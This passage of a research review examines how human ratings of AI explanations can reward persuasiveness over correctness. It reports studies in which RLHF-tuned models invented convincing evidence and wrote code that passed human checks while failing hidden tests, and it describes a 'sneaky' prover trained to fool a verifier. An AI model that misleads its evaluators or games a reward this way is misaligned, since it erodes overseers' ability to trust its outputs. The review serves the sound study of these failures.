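Traces can be persuasive even when people rate them as hard to interpret. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, describe a later experiment by the same group with people who couldn't check the answers themselves. Seeing a trace or a summary made them more likely to accept an answer, whether it was right or wrong.

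### Choosing a different model

Swapping one model for another changes size, training data and style all at once. In *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) looked for a property that might predict which models' traces people prefer. They gave one model's trace to other models and measured consistency, the share of model pairs that then gave the same answer. On questions that ask for a clinical value from a patient's notes, sharing a trace could raise consistency from 25% to 66%.

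Fifteen researchers in computer science or healthcare rated traces for ten of these questions. Two sets of traces came from single models, GPT-OSS-20B and DAPO-Qwen-32B. The other two came from groups of three models, in which two propose short continuations and the third picks the one it scores as least surprising, repeating until the trace is finished. The table shows how much higher the participants rated each set than GPT-OSS-20B's traces, on five-point scales. The last column is the average accuracy of five models that read the traces with any stated answers removed.

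| Source of the traces | Clarity | Ease of following | Confidence | Readers' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS | 0 | 0 | 0 | 39% |
| QwQ and GPT-OSS, with DAPO choosing | +0.31 | +0.12 | +0.15 | 38% |
| DAPO | +1.16 | +0.96 | +1.05 | 38% |
| QwQ and DAPO, with GPT-OSS choosing | +1.58 | +1.37 | +1.36 | 40% |

Traces that produced more consistent answers tended to get higher ratings, and consistency tracked the ratings better than accuracy did. But accuracy varied little between the four sets, so it could hardly have predicted the ratings. Four sets are also very few, since two rankings of four items match exactly by chance one time in 24. Pal and colleagues advise caution for this reason.

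The differences in clarity are probably too large to be due to chance, though the published significance levels look too strong. Each test used 375 pairs of ratings from 15 people, or 25 pairs per person. Each person saw five examples, so the researchers seem to have paired every rating of one set with every rating of the other, which counts each rating five times.

Models given the same trace can agree on a wrong answer, and even with the best-rated traces, models answered wrongly 60% of the time. The participants often lacked the medical knowledge to notice errors, so Pal and colleagues asked for their opinions of the traces instead of testing them on the questions. Perhaps a trace that spells out each step is easier for both people and models to follow, whether or not its conclusion is correct.

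### Temperature, prompts and steering

Some settings apply only while a model is writing. Temperature controls how random the choice of each word is. At zero, the model always picks the most likely word (greedy decoding), and at higher values it samples from several. The prompt is the instruction the model receives, and some models also have a setting for how long they reason.

None of the human studies described here varies temperature or the prompt while keeping the model and the kind of explanation the same. Pal and colleagues compared greedy and sampled traces, but only with automatic measures. The single-model traces that people rated were all greedy. In the automatic comparison, sampled traces gave more consistent answers on the clinical questions and made no real difference on a set of general reasoning tasks.

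A setting that is held fixed can still affect a comparison between models. GPT-OSS-20B has low, medium and high levels of reasoning effort, and the researchers used low because the model answered the clinical questions most accurately at that level. Low effort generally produces shorter traces. People may have found this model's traces unclear because of the setting, and might have ranked the model higher at medium effort.

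Wang and colleagues kept the temperature at zero for the quantized models, which makes the study easier to repeat but gives only one explanation per question. Most chatbots sample their answers, so a user who asks the same question twice may get different explanations. If ratings of those explanations typically differ by half a point, a half-point difference between a model and its compressed version on a single question is weak evidence that compression affected quality. Researchers can measure this variation by having people rate several sampled explanations per question from each model.

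Steering changes a model's internal computations while it writes, without changing its weights, for instance by adding a direction to its activations or increasing its attention to chosen words in the input. Developers can use it to push an explanation towards the evidence that seems to have driven the answer, which they can only ask for in a prompt. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) addresses the general problem of making text explanations follow the model's prediction process while keeping them concise and helpful, including explanations of why a fact-checking model is uncertain.

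Steering is hard to classify as either a model setting or a method setting. If developers steer the model only while it explains, the answer comes from the unsteered model and the explanation from the steered one. People may prefer the steered explanation because it mentions more of the evidence, but their preference doesn't show whether that evidence influenced the answer. That requires a separate faithfulness test on the unsteered model.

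Small panels can detect only strong preferences for steered explanations. If 12 people each choose between a prompted explanation and an equally good steered one, the vote will split 9 to 3 or more unevenly about 15% of the time. At least ten of the 12 would have to agree for the result to be unlikely by chance. Even a unanimous vote would apply only to the explanations those people saw, from one model at one steering strength.

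## Models tuned on human or verifier approval

Developers tune some models to win approval from people or from a second model (a verifier) that checks answers. This tuning rewards what a rating study measures, whereas developers quantize or distil a model for reasons like speed and cost, and any effect on people's ratings is a by-product. If ratings rise after tuning for approval, the explanations may be better, or the model may only have become more persuasive. People were as satisfied with placebic explanations as with informative ones, so a model could learn to earn approval without giving real reasons.

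### How reinforcement learning from human feedback works

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually has three stages, which *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on the Quality and Detectability* (2025) lists as supervised fine-tuning, reward modelling and reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good example answers.

In the second, people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developers train a reward model, r, to predict these choices, often with the formula

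P(people prefer A to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If A's score is one point higher than B's, the reward model predicts that 73% of people will prefer A.

In the third stage, the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty, weighted by β, keeps the model close to where it started:

maximise the average of [r(answer) − β × distance from the starting model]

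This formula has no term for correctness, so correct answers score higher only if the people who made the comparisons could recognise them and preferred them.

Those preferences may also be less settled than the method assumes. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly swapped people's choices between two texts, and people didn't notice 91% of the swaps. They may have forgotten their original choices, so this doesn't show that those choices were random. In a separate simulation, Wu corrupted half of the preference data and used the resulting reward model to pick the best of several answers. The picks were no better than random, yet the reward model's scores kept rising. Swapping half of all two-way choices at random leaves no information, so the poor picks are unsurprising. The rising scores are more worrying, because a developer who looked only at them would think the method was working.

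### Checking answers before and after RLHF

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether people could still spot a model's errors after it was tuned on human approval. They used two models with about 7 billion parameters each, which are small and now outdated.

One model answered questions about long stories by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes and access to the story to decide which option was right. A second model wrote programs, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether each program was correct, which they could do by running it and writing their own tests. For each task, the researchers sampled 250 questions and collected judgements of outputs from the model before and after RLHF. No participant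 saw the same question twice or knew which version had produced an output.

The story model's reward came from either a task-specific reward model, trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, or a general one, trained on preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. The last column of the table covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

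| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | People's error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly changed in any of the three cases, so most of the extra approval was undeserved. With the task-specific reward, people did worse than chance.

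The students didn't try less hard after RLHF, since they spent slightly longer on each program (558 seconds compared with 540), but nine of the ten made more errors. With so few students, this result was barely significant (p = 0.049). The story results were stronger, with p = 0.003 for both rewards.

The participants' comments and tests help explain the errors. After RLHF, the story model invented more convincing evidence, such as statistics about open-access publishing, and contradicted itself less. The programs became harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the student wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, while the original model's program failed the student's first test but passed 58.3% of the benchmark's.

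The programming model was tuned on a reward that imitated a hurried human checker, not on human ratings. In a pilot study, people had typically checked a program with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark. This reward correlated with people's verdicts at 0.59, almost as well as two people's verdicts correlated with each other (0.63).

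Wen and colleagues also trained models with a more accurate reward, which they gave only for a right answer or a program that passed every test. On 160 of the questions, correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell. People's acceptance of wrong outputs rose much less than with the flawed rewards. This suggests that the flawed rewards caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning in general. But the more accurate reward gave the story model no incentive to argue well, and people often found its arguments unconvincing and answered that they were unsure.

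### A dispute over the training setup

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) re-examined the original experiment and found serious problems with its story task. The training code cut each story to at most 482 tokens, although the stories averaged about 5,000. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened stories lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward models' input did not include the story. The model being trained could rarely work out the right answer, and the reward model couldn't recognise one, so a persuasive argument was almost the only way to get a higher reward. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the model gave the same answer letter about 98% of the time, regardless of the question.

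They then gave both models the full story, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and had it reason before answering. With the general reward, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment.

Chandna and colleagues attribute the original failure entirely to the missing text, but one of their results doesn't fit. When they shortened the stories again and hid them from the reward model, but kept the new model and prompts, accuracy stayed near chance and didn't fall as the reward rose. The missing text explains why the model couldn't learn to answer correctly, but the older model or its prompts must also have contributed to the original decline in accuracy.

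Wen and colleagues replied that they limited the information deliberately, because real evaluators also work with limited information. This is a reasonable defence of using a reward model without access to the story, but a weaker one of hiding most of the story from the model that has to answer, since few developers would do that on purpose.

Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study, so nobody knows how well people would have judged the corrected model's arguments. They also didn't retrain the programming model, although they found that its training had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. The original human results still show that people can become worse at spotting errors when a model learns from a reward that barely depends on correctness, but they are much weaker evidence of how often ordinary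 RLHF has this effect.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that more than 80% of a model's responses got the top satisfaction rating after RLHF, a large increase. On political questions, weasel words rose by about 9.8% and empty rhetoric by about 6.1%. The last two figures describe the language of the responses and don't show whether readers came to believe anything false.

### Training against a small verifier

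Rewarding only correctness can also make explanations worse. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school maths and rewarded only correct final answers. Its accuracy rose, but it began to solve each problem in several ways at once, and late in training its solutions were largely unintelligible. DeepSeek R1, whose traces people rated poorly, also learned largely from rewards for correct answers.

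To prevent this, the researchers trained the model (the prover) against a verifier about a thousand times smaller. In each round, the verifier first learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones. The prover then practised two roles. In the helpful role it wrote correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in the sneaky role it wrote wrong ones that fooled it. The next round's verifier also trained on these solutions, so tricks that had fooled the previous verifier stopped working.

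Let V′ be the verifier's score for a solution minus its average score for the prover's other solutions to the same problem in the same role. The reward was

+V′, if V′ is above zero and the solution suits the role

−V′, if V′ is above zero and the solution doesn't suit the role

−1, if V′ is zero or less

Training penalizes a helpful prover's wrong solutions more heavily the more convincing they are, whereas ordinary RLHF rewards convincing wrong solutions. The drawback is that the researchers need to know the right answers during training.

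Seventy-five contractors had 45 seconds per solution to judge whether it was correct. Each person saw equal numbers of right and wrong solutions from each version of the model. The analysis left out four people who did no better than chance, and the study collected 15,983 judgements in all.

The paper shows human accuracy and times only as graphs. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), the company's summary of the work, people made nearly twice as many errors on solutions from the model trained only for correctness as on less optimised ones. They also took longer to reach correct verdicts. With the helpful prover, people became faster and more accurate from round to round, and by the end they judged its solutions as well as those of the starting model. (Every round began again from the starting model, so this training kept solutions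 readable and didn't repair unreadable ones.)

This training improved accuracy only half as much as training for correctness alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives final accuracies of 60% for this training and 80% for correctness alone, which would mean the starting model got about 40% right.

Two details of the human test may have exaggerated the harm from training only for correctness. The researchers left out problems for which they had only right or only wrong solutions. If they did this separately for each model, the problems left for the most accurate model would tend to be the hardest, where people make more errors anyway. They also told contractors to judge the solution rather than the final answer, but apparently scored the contractors' judgements by the final answer. A contractor who rejected a muddled solution that happened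 to reach the right answer would have been marked wrong.

Kirchner and colleagues also tried rewarding the prover only for convincing the verifier, as RLHF does with its reward model. People's accuracy didn't change significantly over three rounds, but this was a pilot with ten people who saw the rounds in order over about a month, so practice or fatigue could have hidden a change. The finding that people became worse at judging sneaky solutions comes from the same pilot.

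Kirchner and colleagues define legibility as how well someone can check a solution, regardless of how the model reached it, so a perfectly legible solution may not be faithful to the model's actual reasoning.

Kim and Lee tried to avoid the loss of accuracy by splitting the work between two models. They trained a solver only to be correct, and a translator to rewrite the solver's solutions so that a small verifier could check them. On 1,024 test problems, the solver got 57.0% right and the translator 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for a single model trained the older way. They call the translator "faithful" because its final answer matched the solver's 99.8% of the time. Matching answers is a much weaker standard than faithfulness to the solver's computation, since the translator could reach the same answer by a different argument. Kim and Lee didn't test the translations on people, so it is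 unclear whether people would find them easier to check.

### Explanations of mortgage decisions

Cheng, Wang and Ghose (2026), in *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making*, tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to approve or deny mortgage applications and explain its decisions. It first learned from examples written by GPT-5. Reinforcement learning then rewarded decisions that matched the real lender's, and a final stage rewarded messages to applicants for their tone:

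tone reward = 1 if the text is at or below an eighth-grade reading level (otherwise 0) + politeness score (0 to 1)

The politeness score rises with the share of words in phrases like "thank you" and "please". The training used no human ratings, but raters usually like readability and politeness.

110 online workers compared messages from the tuned and untuned models for the same applications, without knowing which was which. They preferred the tuned model's message in 418 of 536 comparisons (78%). On five-point scales, their ratings rose from 3.835 to 4.212 for clarity, from 3.742 to 4.139 for trustworthiness and from 3.692 to 4.447 for satisfaction. Three loan professionals also preferred the tuned model's expert-facing explanations, which were generated without the tone training, in 24 of 30 comparisons.

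Cheng and colleagues measured correctness separately, by comparing the model's decisions on other applications with the lenders'. Accuracy on the applicant-facing version rose from 63.2% to 82.5%. A model that approved everyone would have scored about 76%, because lenders had approved that share of the test applications, so the improvement is less impressive than it looks.

The published precision and recall also show how often each version said yes. Recall is the share of lender-approved applications that the model approved, and precision is the share of the model's approvals that lenders had approved too, so

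share approved by the model = recall × 0.757 ÷ precision

The last two columns of the table come from this calculation.

| Version of the model | Accuracy | Applications approved | Lender-denied applications approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 63.2% | 59% | 41% |
| After training for accuracy | 84.0% | 75% | 31% |
| After training for tone | 82.5% | 88% | 62% |

After the tone training, the model was much more lenient and approved twice as many of the applications that lenders had denied, although its accuracy barely changed. Cheng and colleagues still conclude that the training changed the style without materially changing the decisions. Perhaps the model became more lenient because a short, polite message is easier to write when the news is good.

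The tuned model's higher approval rate could explain part of the preference for it, because the workers chose the message they would rather receive as the applicant, and most people would rather hear that they got the loan. If the applications they saw were like those in the test set, the tuned model would have approved 29 percentage points more of them than the untuned one. If people always chose an approval over a denial and otherwise split evenly, they would have preferred the tuned model about 64% of the time, even with equally good explanations. That is about 14 points above an even split, or half of the tuned model's actual lead.

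The workers also seem to have responded to more than the wording. They rated the tuned messages almost half a point more polite, although both models' messages had the same average politeness density on the test set (0.223).

The ratings aren't split by whether the decision was right, so they don't show whether people found wrong approvals as clear and trustworthy as right ones. A model that had learned only to be pleasant could have received the same ratings, so the separate accuracy figures are needed to tell the difference. The workers never compared the models before and after the tone training, so it is unclear how much of the preference came from tone.

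### Scoring right and wrong items separately

To tell better explanations from more persuasive ones, researchers need items whose correctness they already know, and they need to score the right and wrong ones separately. The overall approval rate mixes three quantities:

approval = share correct × acceptance of right items + share wrong × acceptance of wrong items

The table gives an invented example in which approval rises from 62% to 69% for three different reasons.

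| | Share correct | Right items accepted | Wrong items accepted | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 60% | 70% | 50% | 62% |
| Explanations easier to check | 60% | 95% | 30% | 69% |
| Explanations more persuasive | 60% | 75% | 60% | 69% |
| Answers more accurate | 95% | 70% | 50% | 69% |

People accept more right items and fewer wrong ones when explanations become easier to check, but they accept more of both when explanations only become more persuasive. In the last row, the model makes fewer mistakes, but people are no better at telling right items from wrong ones. With ratings on a five-point scale, researchers can distinguish these cases by comparing the average rating for right items with the average for wrong ones.

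The versions should answer the same questions, because otherwise one may look more persuasive only because its mistakes are on harder questions. Wen and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing acceptance only on questions that both versions got wrong.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in acceptance of wrong items from about 40% to 50%, researchers would need roughly 380 independent judgements of wrong items for each version. If a model is wrong only 5% of the time, a random sample would need about 7,600 outputs to include that many, so it makes more sense to select wrong outputs deliberately. People who know that half the items are wrong will probably be more suspicious than ordinary users, so this test may underestimate how often users accept errors.

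Collections of annotated mistakes, such as the one in *FindTheFlaws* by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, can help show whether raters can spot errors at all. Raters still have to be tested on the tuned model's own mistakes, because tuning may change which mistakes a model makes and how it presents them.

A correct answer can also come with an unfaithful explanation, so a study of explanations has to establish which are faithful. For the mortgage model, researchers could change the application detail that the explanation gives as the reason and check whether the decision changes. They could then compare ratings of faithful and unfaithful explanations for correct decisions only. None of the studies of tuned models described here did this with human raters.
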